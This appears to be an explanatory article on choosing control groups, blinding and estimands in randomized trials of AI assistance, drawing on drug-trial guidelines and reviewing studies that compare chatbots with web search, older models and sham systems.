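# Active controls in trials of AI assistance: search engines, older models, sham systems and degraded tools

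## Control groups, blinding and expectations in trials of AI assistance

A trial of AI assistance measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. The system is usually a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), and the tasks range from writing code to growing cells in a laboratory. Researchers divide participants into groups, or arms, give one arm the AI and compare its results with those of another arm, which receives the control condition. The simplest control is a no-tool control, in which that arm receives nothing. An active control gives it something in place of the AI, such as a search engine, an older model, an assistant the researchers have deliberately made worse, or a sham system that looks like AI help but gives none.

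Researchers often use "uplift" to mean the change in human performance caused by access to the AI, relative to a stated control condition. Uplift can be zero or negative, and it depends heavily on the control condition. For example, an assistant that greatly helps people with no other tools may add little for people who already have a good search engine.

### Random assignment and the counterfactual

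Suppose a paralegal finishes a memo in three hours with an AI assistant. The assistant's effect is the difference between those three hours and the time she would have needed for the same memo, on the same morning, without the assistant. Nobody can observe that second time, called the counterfactual, so trials use a control group to estimate it.

Drug researchers' standard reference on control groups is ICH E10, a guideline that regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States wrote with the drug industry. The American version, FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), says the major purpose of a control group is to separate the outcomes a treatment causes from outcomes with other causes, such as the natural course of a disease or the expectations of patients and observers.

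A control group shows the effect of the treatment only if the arms are otherwise alike. Early adopters of AI tend to be more skilled or more motivated than other people, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trials of this kind, so simply comparing users with non-users exaggerates the benefit. When chance alone decides who gets the assistant, skill, motivation and unmeasured traits even out across the arms on average.

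In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. One arm of 77 people had LLMs and the internet. The control arm of 76 had the internet only, with every known LLM tool blocked. An independent statistician assigned participants at random, using a program that took its starting values from a public source of random numbers so that outsiders could audit the draw. The statistician then loaded the list directly into a database that hid it from the study staff.

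### Who can be blind to the assignment

Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start of a trial, but differences can develop later if people know who is in which arm. Blinding keeps that knowledge from them, and in a double-blind trial neither the participants nor the investigators have it. The FDA text lists ways this knowledge can distort a result. Patients who know they are on the real drug may report better outcomes because they expect a benefit. Observers may overlook improvement in an untreated group. Staff may try harder to obtain missing data in one arm, and an analyst may choose a statistical method that gives the result they want.

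Blinding is easy with a pill because a dummy can copy everything except the active ingredient, which participants can't see. With a chatbot, the treatment is the answers the user reads, so anyone without one notices within seconds. Hong and colleagues judged it infeasible to blind their participants for this reason. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices working on computer-based biology problems, states that no placebo for LLM treatment exists and warns that expectations may have biased its estimates. The statement about placebos is too strong as a general claim, since experimenters have built sham AI systems for short tasks, but a sham seems unlikely to go undetected through eight weeks of open-ended questions.

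Researchers can often hide *which* assistant a person is using, even when they can't hide that the person is using one. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) recruited 162 US-based workers and varied the landing page that introduced the chatbot separately from the model that produced its answers. This partial blinding is a major reason to use an older or weaker model as the control.

Full blinding is possible when the AI is not what is being tested. In *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025), the same AI guide led all 100 participants through their session, and only the mental task differed between the arms. The consent form mentioned two groups without describing either task, and nobody told participants which group they were in. Because both arms had the guide, such a trial can isolate the effect of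 the task but not the effect of the guide.

Graders and analysts are much easier to blind than users. Hong and colleagues gave each participant a secret code for submitting samples and a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for everyday use in the laboratory. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples but had no part in the design, assessment or analysis. The team mixed samples from both arms into batches before testing them, so that arrival time would not reveal a sample's arm. They also wrote the analysis code before learning who had been in which arm.

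Graders can't tell from a tube of cells whether a participant used a chatbot, but they might be able to tell from an essay or computer code. A grader who recognizes an LLM's phrasing is no longer blind. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers strip the metadata, shuffle the order and use graders with no other role in the study, but these steps leave the style unchanged.

Blind grading also guards only against bias in the scoring. If a participant does better work because having the AI makes her try harder, a blind grader will correctly give it a higher score.

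### Expectancy, novelty and attention

An expectancy effect is a change in performance caused by what participants believe about their tool rather than by what it does. For example, a student who is convinced that a chatbot makes her good at statistics might attempt hard problems she would otherwise have skipped, and solve some of them without its help.

Beliefs in the control arm matter just as much, and they can bias the result in either direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes two reactions among people who know they don't have the AI. Some get discouraged and try less hard, which makes the AI look better than it is (resentful demoralization). Others work harder to prove they can keep up, which shrinks the measured difference between the arms (compensatory rivalry). A trial without blinding therefore has a bias of unknown size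 and usually unknown direction.

Researchers have not settled how much expectations alter performance. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, users' ratings of chatbots followed their expectations more than the chatbots' performance. But *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports a placebo experiment with computer input devices in which supposed AI support raised people's expectations but changed neither their measured performance nor their later assessments. Operating an input device leaves little room for extra effort or a change of strategy, so this null result may not apply to writing or research with a chatbot.

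A novelty effect is a temporary change in effort or interest because a tool is new to the user. For example, an office team gets an assistant, plays with it all week out of curiosity and produces more reports than usual. Two months later, the curiosity and the extra output are gone. Researchers who ended a trial after the first week would have attributed all the extra output to the assistant itself.

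An attention effect, or Hawthorne effect, is a change in behaviour because somebody is watching or taking an interest. For example, a call-centre worker who knows a researcher will read the transcripts takes more care with each customer. If both arms get the same attention, the effect raises both and largely cancels out in the comparison. The comparison is biased when the AI arm gets more attention, such as a longer introduction from an enthusiastic researcher. Hong and colleagues dealt with one version of this problem by giving everybody the same four-hour course on using LLMs before randomisation, including the people who would then spend eight weeks without one.

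*Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the control arm a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features switched off. This removes differences in convenience between the two pieces of software, but participants looking at a disabled chat window still know what they are missing, and seeing it may make them mind more. A more ambitious remedy is to give the control arm a tool of its own, so that those participants also have something to learn and a reason to hope it will help.

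### The five kinds of control group in ICH E10

The ICH E10 guideline dates from July 2000, and the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials* still lists it as the version in force. It sorts control groups into five types, based on what they receive and how people come to be in them. The guideline predates chatbots by two decades, so the right-hand column of the table below is an analogy.

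| Type in ICH E10 | What the control group is in a drug trial | Counterpart in a trial of AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | People who take a dummy that looks the same and lacks the drug | Sham AI |
| No treatment | People who go without the study treatment and know it | No tool |
| Dose comparison | People who take another dose or schedule of the same drug | Weaker model or degraded assistant |
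| Active treatment | People who take a different drug, already known to work | Web search |
| External or historical | Patients from outside the trial, often from an earlier period | Control group of an earlier trial |

In ICH E10, an active control is a drug that works, as opposed to a placebo. In AI trials, the term also covers any convincing substitute, including sham systems.

A placebo, combined with random assignment and blinding, controls for every influence on the outcome except the drug's own action. A sham AI system is meant to do the same for AI assistance, but it works only while participants believe it is real. The FDA also notes that some placebos are not inert, such as a skin cream that may benefit the skin even without the drug. A sham chatbot could likewise help participants, since writing out a problem clearly sometimes makes it much easier to solve.

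The guideline reserves no-treatment controls for trials in which blinding is difficult and the outcomes are objective enough that knowing the assignment is unlikely to affect them. Trials of AI assistance nearly always meet the first condition, but it is less clear that they meet the second. Whether a program passes its tests is objective, but it depends on how hard the programmer tried, and knowing the assignment could change that.

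Dose is the loosest of the five analogies, because doses lie on a single scale while two models can differ in several abilities at once. A weaker model does resemble a lower dose in that both arms can use an identical chat window. An assistant with planted errors may even do harm. Under the guideline, beating an active control shows that a new drug works even if the control's dose was too low, but not if the control could be harmful. An AI that outperforms a misleading assistant might therefore still be no better than no assistant.

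Web search fits the role of active control because it is an established tool that people would otherwise use. A trial that compares AI assistance with web search generally needs more participants than one that compares it with no assistance, because the expected difference between two working treatments is smaller than the difference between one of them and a placebo.

The guideline's strongest warning is about historical controls. Without random assignment, nobody can be sure that the groups were comparable. Untreated patients from the past also tend to do worse than similar control patients in randomized trials, which makes the new treatment look better than it is. The guideline limits the design to dramatic effects in diseases with a highly predictable course, and few tasks that people do with computers are that predictable.

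### What practitioners report

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) approached 53 researchers who run these trials and interviewed 16 of them, in July and August 2025, about what goes wrong. They found candidates through a literature search, AI companies' published reports and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Fourteen of the 16 worked at American institutions, and only one worked at an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, with samples from under 20 people to nearly 5,000 (the median was 110). Six studies concerned biology, and seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. Two team members independently coded each transcript. The interviews are good evidence of which problems experienced researchers run into, but weak evidence of how common each problem is.

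Interviewees described choosing a control condition as a central difficulty, and practice varied widely. Some studies allowed basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others gave the control arm access to human experts or alternative software. According to the interviewees, an LLM joins a collection of existing tools, some of which already contain AI, rather than replacing a single one. One interviewee noted that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and concluded that an effect is "always relative to something". Another expected more cheating by control participants than in a drug trial, where control patients can't easily get the drug. Interviewees suggested that researchers state which technology or workflow the AI displaces, and that the field agree on standard sets of control tools for common settings.

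Paskov and colleagues also distinguish control conditions from baselines, terms that many writers use interchangeably. A control condition is used to identify the causal effect within one trial, while a baseline is a reference point for comparing the size of effects across studies or over time. If a trial in 2026 gives its control arm that year's search engines, the result shows what the AI adds to search in 2026. Measuring how much more people can do than they could with the tools of 2023 requires a 2023 baseline, which the trial's control arm doesn't supply. One interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point moves up every year along with the tools, so each new study may find a modest gain while the total gain goes unnoticed.

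The interviewees agreed that hiding the AI from its users is often infeasible, and they regarded blind assessors and analysts as a partial remedy. Paskov and colleagues also ask whether behaviour driven by expectations is an error to remove or a part of how people really use AI. No procedure can settle this, and the answer depends on who is asking. If a company buys an assistant, its employees' enthusiasm or suspicion will affect how they use it, so an estimate that includes those effects is close to what the company needs, provided these attitudes last. A safety researcher using the same estimate to measure what the model can do has to remove the effects of expectations first.

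## What each comparison estimates

Suppose researchers want to know how much a new chatbot helps people write short reports on unfamiliar subjects. They randomly assign participants to five arms, and graders who don't know which arm each report came from score it from 0 to 100. The scores in this example are invented.

| Arm | What participants believe | Mean score | New model's lead over this arm |
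|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | They have no help | 50 | 22 |
| Sham AI that does nothing useful | An AI is helping them | 53 | 19 |
| Web search | A search engine is helping them | 60 | 12 |
| Older model | An AI is helping them | 66 | 6 |
| New model | An AI is helping them | 72 | – |

The new model's effect is therefore 22, 19, 12 or 6 points, depending on the control. All four estimates are correct, and they vary because the controls differ in the tool people use, what people believe about it, or both.

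### The tool part and the belief part

*Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski, 2023) treats a vaccination as two interventions, the injection and the message about what was in it, and writes a person's outcome as a function of both. For AI assistance, the equivalent is Y(tool, belief), the score a person would get with a certain tool while holding a certain belief about it. Each person has one such score for every combination of tool and belief, but all except one are counterfactual, so trials compare averages.

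The new model's lead over no tool then splits in two:

Y(new model, AI help) − Y(no tool, no help)
= [Y(new model, AI help) − Y(no tool, AI help)] + [Y(no tool, AI help) − Y(no tool, no help)]
= 19 + 3

In the first bracket, the tool changes and the belief stays the same, so the tool accounts for 19 points. In the second, only the belief changes, so the belief accounts for 3 points.

A two-arm trial that compares a chatbot with nothing can produce the 22, but it can't separate the part due to participants' beliefs from the rest. *Elucidating some common biases in randomized controlled trials using directed acyclic graphs* (Gabriel, Ocampo and Sjölander, 2025) explains why for drug trials without blinding. All participants know whether they are taking the drug, so the data include nobody whose belief about their treatment differs from the treatment they received. Researchers can estimate the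 part of the effect that bypasses belief only by assuming that beliefs don't influence the outcome, and that assumption is what is in doubt.

The direct solution is to assign tool and belief separately. In a balanced placebo design, researchers tell half of the treated participants and half of the untreated that they got the treatment, and tell the rest that they didn't. According to Stensrud and colleagues, this design has been used for nausea treatments, nicotine, alcohol and caffeine. They know of no vaccine trial that used it, and they consider such a trial ethically problematic because people who wrongly think they are vaccinated may take more risks. With chatbots the obstacle is practical, because a sham can persuade someone without AI that she has it, but it is hard to see what would persuade someone reading a chatbot's fluent answers that she has no help.

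Stensrud and colleagues also propose a less demanding method. Researchers run an ordinary blinded trial and ask participants which treatment they think they received. They then average the outcomes of similar people who share an arm and a belief, and weight those averages by how common each kind of person is. This works only if both beliefs occur in both arms and no unmeasured trait affects both belief and outcome. An open chatbot trial fails the first condition because participants know which arm they are in. Researchers could instead ask participants to rate how much help they expect, and the ratings would probably overlap between arms. But strong writers may expect little from a chatbot and also score well without one, which violates the second condition if writing skill is unmeasured.

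Evidence on the size of the belief part is mixed. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants responded faster and performed better with a fake AI system, even when told to expect poor performance. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* found no such improvement, even though most participants said they noticed some AI support. The belief part can also be negative. A writer who trusts her chatbot may stop checking facts, much as a vaccinated person who drops her precautions loses some of the vaccine's benefit.

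### The same model against each control

The 22-point difference from **no tool** includes the full effect of the tool and the full effect of participants' beliefs about it. If participants without the AI score 50 instead of 52 because they are discouraged at missing out on it, 2 of the 22 points come from the trial itself.

In a comparison with a **sham**, both arms believe they have AI help, so the 19-point lead is due entirely to the tool. But if half the sham arm realizes the system is a sham and their scores fall back to 50, the arm's mean drops to 51.5 and the lead rises to 20.5 points.

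In the comparison with **search**, the meaning of the 12-point difference depends on how much help search users expect, which few people could guess in advance. The difference is due entirely to the tools if search users expect as much help as AI users do, but partly to belief if they expect less. The table below assumes that full belief in the tool adds 3 points for a search user, the same as in the sham arm.

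| Help that search users expect | Their score if they expected as much as AI users | Tool part of the 12 | Belief part of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as AI users | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Half as much | 61.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 63 | 9 | 3 |

In the bottom row, a more enthusiastic introduction to the search engine could shrink the measured lead from 12 points to 9 without any change to either tool. The measured lead can also understate the difference between the tools. If search users gain 2 points by trying harder to prove that they don't need AI, the true difference is 14.

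When the control is an **older model**, participants in both arms know they have a chatbot, and researchers can avoid saying which one. The 6 points are then close to a pure difference between tools, at least at first. Participants may work out which model they have from the quality of its answers, and expectations in the two arms then diverge. Stensrud and colleagues point out the same problem in medicine, where patients may guess their treatment correctly because it is working.

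Whether that drift counts as part of the tool's effect depends on how the effect is defined. Gabriel and colleagues illustrate their definition with a weight-loss drug. A change in a patient's diet counts as an effect of the drug if it happens because the drug reduced her appetite, but not if it happens because she believes she got the drug. By that rule, a writer's extra questions are an effect of the model if she asks them because its last answers were useful, but an effect of belief if she asks them because she has concluded that she has the new version.

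Against a **degraded assistant**, the new model's lead can exceed 22 points. If an assistant with planted errors misleads its users so often that they average 46, the lead is 26 points. Seven of those points are harm done by the degraded assistant, since people who trusted a useless assistant just as much scored 53. Such a comparison is useful for measuring the harm of wrong advice but is a poor measure of the benefit of AI.

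### When belief changes what the tool does

The split into 19 and 3 depends on whether the tool or the belief changes first. Suppose participants used the new model but believed it was an ordinary help page, and they averaged 67. Changing the tool first would then give a tool part of 17 (from 50 to 67) and a belief part of 5 (from 67 to 72), with the total still 22.

Those 2 points are an interaction. Belief adds 3 points for people with no tool and 5 for people with the new model, perhaps because believers ask more questions and only a real model gives good answers. Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, write the outcome as a sum with a separate term for the interaction. In the example, 72 = 50 (baseline) + 17 (tool alone) + 3 (belief alone) + 2 (interaction).

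Chassang and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical antidepressant that eases social anxiety and so helps only patients who go out and meet people. Patients who are told they have a 50% chance of getting the drug may stay at home, and the trial then shows no effect. If they are told 75%, more of them go out, and the same drug appears to work. Chassang and colleagues therefore suggest randomising the chance of treatment as well as the treatment, and telling participants their chance.

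Chassang and colleagues also reanalysed six existing antidepressant trials in which the chance of receiving the drug ranged from 50% to 70%. For paroxetine, they found no effect of the drug alone or of belief alone, but an interaction of 3.4 points on a depression scale. For imipramine, they found a drug effect and a belief effect of 5.1 points, with no interaction. They call the evidence only suggestive, because patients were not randomly assigned among the trials and those with better odds may have differed in other ways. The design itself would suit comparisons of two chatbots, because researchers can tell participants the odds of getting the new model while hiding which one they have.

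Chassang and colleagues credit the interaction to the treatment because nobody can get it without the treatment. On that view, the sham comparison's 19, which is also the easier number to obtain, is a better measure of the new model's value than 17.

In practice the order may matter little. Xu, Olivas-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Unblinding*, used this kind of split on two trials of a hormone injection against preterm birth. The first trial found a reduction of 18.6 percentage points and the second found none. Patients or doctors might have guessed who was getting the hormone from reactions at the injection site, which were more common with the hormone than with the placebo. Nobody had recorded what they believed, so Xu and colleagues used those reactions and later prescriptions as stand-ins. They estimated that the part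 of the effect not due to such unblinding was a reduction of 19.2 points in the first trial and essentially zero in the second, so unblinding doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Splitting the effect in the other order barely changed their conclusions. The estimates depend on the stand-ins being good ones.

### Add-on and replacement comparisons

In the example, people with the new model have no search engine, so the 12-point lead over search comes from a replacement comparison, which tests AI against the tool it replaces. An add-on comparison tests AI plus the usual tools against the usual tools alone. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues made an add-on comparison, since both arms had the internet.

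Adding AI to search and replacing search with AI can have quite different effects. Suppose a sixth arm gets both the new model and search and averages 74. Adding AI to search then gains 14 points, while replacing search with AI gains 12. An organisation deciding whether to buy a chatbot for people who will keep their browsers needs the 14-point estimate.

Drug researchers routinely use add-on studies, but the FDA guideline on control groups uses "replacement study" differently, for trials that add a new drug or placebo to standard treatment and then gradually withdraw the standard treatment. According to the guideline, an add-on study shows only that the *combination* works, and the approach generally succeeds only when the two drugs act by different mechanisms. A chatbot and a search engine overlap a good deal because both supply facts, and the more they overlap, the less either adds to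 the other.

An add-on effect can be negative, because people don't always know when to ignore the extra tool. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether to allow AI tools for each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Even afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%, so they had little reason to stop using it. The tools dated from February to June 2025 and are long out of date, but the result shows that a tool can slow down even skilled people who are free not to use it.

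Users of an assistant spend easily overlooked time describing the task, waiting, and checking and repairing the answer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the checking step and shows how too much trust makes work faster but worse. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, and a worker thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does. She checks less and saves about 12 minutes per task. Once somebody has dealt with the extra errors she let through, the total loss is 33.5 minutes.

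Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine figures each. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Only the reviewer's belief about the drafter changed, but people may react differently from an AI. Lijo also cites a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a task chosen to be just beyond the AI's abilities. Those with AI finished sooner but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Over-trust could explain this, but as Lijo says, the consultants may instead have decided that careful checking wasn't worth the effort in an experiment.

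### Estimands

With so many possible effects, researchers need to say in advance which one they want. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) uses the word *estimand* for a precise description of the effect a trial is meant to measure. The estimand is the target, the estimator is the method of calculation and the estimate is the number that comes out. A complete estimand for the comparison with search would specify:

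- **The treatments compared:** the new model without search, against search without any chatbot.
- **The population:** say, office workers who write reports but have no training in the subject.
- **The variable:** the blind graders' score from 0 to 100.
- **Intercurrent events:** what to do about things that happen after the start and change the meaning of the score, such as a search user secretly opening a chatbot.
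- **The summary:** the difference between the two mean scores.

The fourth item can change the answer a lot. Suppose a fifth of the search arm secretly uses the new model and scores 72, like everyone else who has it. The search arm's mean rises to 62.4 and the lead falls to 9.6. In the FDA text's terms, a treatment policy strategy estimates what happens when an organisation *tells* people to use search only, so the answer is 9.6. A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened if the search arm had been unable to use a chatbot, so the answer is still 12. A misuse researcher who wants to know what AI adds to the internet usually needs the hypothetical estimate.

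Dropping the participants who broke the rules doesn't reliably produce the 12. They may be more ambitious or more desperate than the rest, and analysts can't drop the matching people from the AI arm because nobody knows who there would have cheated if assigned to search.

The choice of summary matters most when the outcome is time. If AI lengthens one task from 10 minutes to 15 and shortens another from 100 minutes to 80, the average of the two time ratios shows a 15% slowdown, but the ratio of the total times shows a 14% reduction. Lijo recommends the ratio of mean times, because managers want to know how many hours they will save overall. Lijo's reanalysis of Becker and colleagues' data gives a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the estimand.

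None of these averages measures how many people or tasks the AI helped. Becker and colleagues timed each task under only one condition, so we don't know how long it would have taken under the other. From the two sets of times, Lijo calculates that AI sped up between 3% and 82% of the tasks, a range too wide to be very informative.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template sentence for reporting results, with blanks for the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For the example, the completed sentence might read, "Among office workers, assignment to the new model raised report scores by 12 points, compared with web search, in a single two-hour session." A real report would also include a confidence interval. The word "uplift" alone doesn't specify these details. The same guidelines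 note that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human performance involved.

### Assay sensitivity

Suppose that people using the new model and people using search both average 60. The tie suggests that AI is no better than search, but it doesn't show whether either tool helps. Both tools help by 10 points if people with no tool average 50, and neither tool helps if people with no tool also average 60.

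A tie can also result from the task's difficulty. If the task is so hard that everybody scores about 4, or so easy that everybody scores about 97, even a large difference between tools may not show. The FDA guideline on control groups uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial that finds a real difference has demonstrated assay sensitivity, but one that finds no difference needs other evidence of it.

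The guideline lists ways in which a drug trial loses assay sensitivity, and most have close parallels here:

- Patients don't take the drug, or participants barely open the chatbot.
- Patients take other medicines, or control participants use a forbidden AI.
- Patients would have recovered anyway, or participants could already do the task.
- Assessors know that everybody is on some active drug and tend to see improvement everywhere. Graders who know that every participant had a good tool could make the same mistake.

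Its main remedy is a third arm. If the trial with the tie at 60 also has a no-tool arm that scores 50, the researchers know that the task can show a 10-point benefit. They still don't know whether the trial could detect a 2-point difference between the tools, which depends partly on sample size.

Without a third arm, researchers must rely on earlier trials. To argue that a new drug works because it is nearly as good as an old one, they set a margin, the largest shortfall they will accept. The margin can't exceed the smallest benefit that the old drug reliably has over placebo. If earlier trials had shown that search reliably adds at least 6 points on this kind of report, then an AI that trails search by 6 might add nothing. For some conditions, including depression and anxiety, effective drugs fail to beat placebo so often that researchers can't set such a margin, according to the guideline.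 The same would apply to tasks on which search helps only sometimes.

Incentives make this worse. Researchers who hope to find a difference have a strong reason to run a careful trial, since sloppiness usually makes the arms' results look more alike. According to the guideline, this incentive is weaker when researchers hope to find no difference. An AI developer testing whether its model helps people do something dangerous has this weaker incentive, because it hopes to find no difference and careless work tends to produce that result.

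### When effects add up

Within the five-arm trial, the effects add up exactly. Search beats no tool by 10 points and the new model beats search by 12, so the new model beats no tool by 22. Because these effects are differences between three means, they add up whatever mix of tool and belief effects each mean contains.

Percentage increases compound rather than add. Search raises the no-tool score by 20% and the new model raises the search score by 20%, so the new model's score is 44% above the no-tool score (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Risk ratios also multiply.

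The separate benefits of two tools also don't always add up to the benefit of having both. Search alone added 10 points and the new model alone added 22, but the arm with both scored 74 rather than 82 because the tools partly do the same job. In a trial cited by the FDA guideline, aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase did have independent, additive effects on survival after a heart attack, which the researchers could tell because they had tested every combination.

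Adding effects from different trials can give the wrong total, even if the trials use the same people, task and search engine. Suppose one trial finds search 11 points better than no tool, and another finds the new model 14 points better than search. The sum is 25, but the new model's true lead over no tool could be 22. This would happen if search users scored 61 in the first trial, where they had the better of the two options, and 58 in the second, where they had missed out on the AI. Adding the effects assumes the two search scores are equal, so the total is 3 points too high. The same error can occur at each step in a chain of comparisons between successive models.

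Real trials differ in more than morale. Xu and colleagues compared two hormone trials that used the same treatment regimen, had nearly identical entry criteria and each included a placebo arm. The trials' estimates of the same effect still differed by almost 20 percentage points.

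## Web search against chatbots on work and decision tasks

People who need a fact for a decision usually look it up online, so web search is the natural control for many work and decision tasks. With a no-tool control, the chatbot's measured benefit would include the benefit of facts that people could also have found with a search engine.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested an AI system called CORA without giving anyone guidelines or search tools in its place. Physicians answered each of 16 medical questions unaided, then saw CORA's answer and the documents it cited, and then kept or changed their own answer. They were told not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other outside sources, so the gain in accuracy is a gain over memory alone. Some of it may have come from reading the cited documents, which a physician could perhaps have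 found with a search, or from looking at the question a second time.

When the control group has a search engine, both groups can draw on published information. The main difference is that search users have to find, read and combine it themselves, while the LLM does this for its users. A search engine returns links to several sources, so users can see who published them and whether they agree. An LLM can save users work by answering a complicated question directly, but it usually gives them less to check the answer against.

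### Replacing search

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared a search engine with an LLM-based tool on an everyday purchasing decision. In the spring of 2023, 90 Americans hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. Each of five tasks offered two SUVs, and the right choice was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. One group used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. The other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered from what the model had learned in training.

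The researchers stopped the GPT-3.5 tool from holding a conversation, so each query stood alone, as in a search engine. This made the tool weaker than the chatbots of the time but the comparison cleaner. Both groups also got a short tutorial and a notepad, and could make up to ten queries per task.

On the first four tasks, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% with the LLM and 92% with search. The fifth task was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to get this car's cargo space wrong because it gave the figure with the rear seats up. On this task, 47% of LLM users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search users.

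The search group shows that the 47% result was due to the model's answers, rather than to a harder fifth question or to people being tired by then. Search users faced the same question at the same point and did as well as before.

Of the 51 LLM users, 30 asked only one question on that task. Twenty-three of them got a wrong answer and chose the wrong vehicle, and most of those 23 had pasted the task's central question straight into the tool. Nobody who got a wrong answer checked it. The 11 people who split the problem into four or more queries all got accurate answers and chose correctly. Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, so the LLM users apparently hadn't noticed the errors.

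In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to reduce this overreliance. Everyone used an LLM tool, this time built on GPT-3, and the groups differed only in how it displayed measurements. One group saw plain text, another saw measurements in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less and in green otherwise, and a third saw only the red highlighting. On the task where the model tended to err, 26% chose correctly with plain text, 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone. The colours helped largely by prompting people to ask the tool again.

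To make a second query helpful, the researchers fed the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of that task, so a follow-up usually produced the right figure. In ordinary use, a model that is wrong once may well be wrong again, which would reduce the benefit of highlighting. This experiment also had no search group, so it can't show whether highlighting helps LLM users perform as well as search users. The 93% from the first experiment can't be used for that comparison, because the two experiments used different models.

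Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger replacement comparison in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups were each given an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

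LLM users did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. Across all groups, about 43% of choices were correct. LLM users were worse at naming relevant conditions. They named at least one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The models performed much better alone, naming a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the full scenarios directly. In conversation with participants, they named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because participants left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message containing only part of the necessary information. Participants then often failed to pick the right suggestion. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those participants finally listed,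 so participants were hardly better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

Bean and colleagues didn't test why the control group did better. One possible reason is that a health website lists symptoms the reader hadn't thought to mention, while a chatbot that asks few questions relies on what the user tells it. Web access can't fully explain the difference, because Command R+ searched the internet before answering and its users still named fewer relevant conditions than the control group.

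Because no group worked without any source, the tie on courses of action doesn't show whether search or chatbots helped at all.

Telling control participants to use "whatever you would use at home" is also a looser control than giving them a search engine. Some relied on their own knowledge, and not everyone followed the instructions. Bean and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of *instructing* people to use an LLM, which is a treatment policy estimate in the FDA's terms.

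In programming, replacing search with a chatbot gave a clear advantage. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science students in Australia 30 minutes to complete three short C programs. One group had ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and no search engine, while the other had Google with its AI features switched off and the major AI sites blocked. The ChatGPT group earned 89% of the available points on automated tests and the Google group earned 69%, but the ChatGPT group later remembered less about the work.

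The analysis included 55 of the 59 students. The researchers dropped one student from the ChatGPT group for never using ChatGPT, but students in the Google group could stay in the analysis without using Google. Dropping one student can't explain a 20-point gap, but the same rule could bias a trial in which many people didn't use the AI.

In *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025), 36 people at two American universities chose statistical tests and calculated sample sizes for planned studies. Half could use only PowerGPT, an AI tool built for this work, and received brief training in it. The others could use textbooks, statistical software and search engines such as Google, but no AI. This comparison can't show whether PowerGPT's specialised design helped, because an ordinary chatbot might have done just as well against textbooks and Google. Only a third group with such a chatbot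 could show what the specialisation adds. The paper nevertheless says that any difference between its two groups could be attributed to PowerGPT specifically "rather than general AI assistance".

### Adding a chatbot to search

Trials with physicians more often let the AI group keep using web search. This suits the setting, since a hospital that buys a chatbot is unlikely to take away its doctors' reference works.

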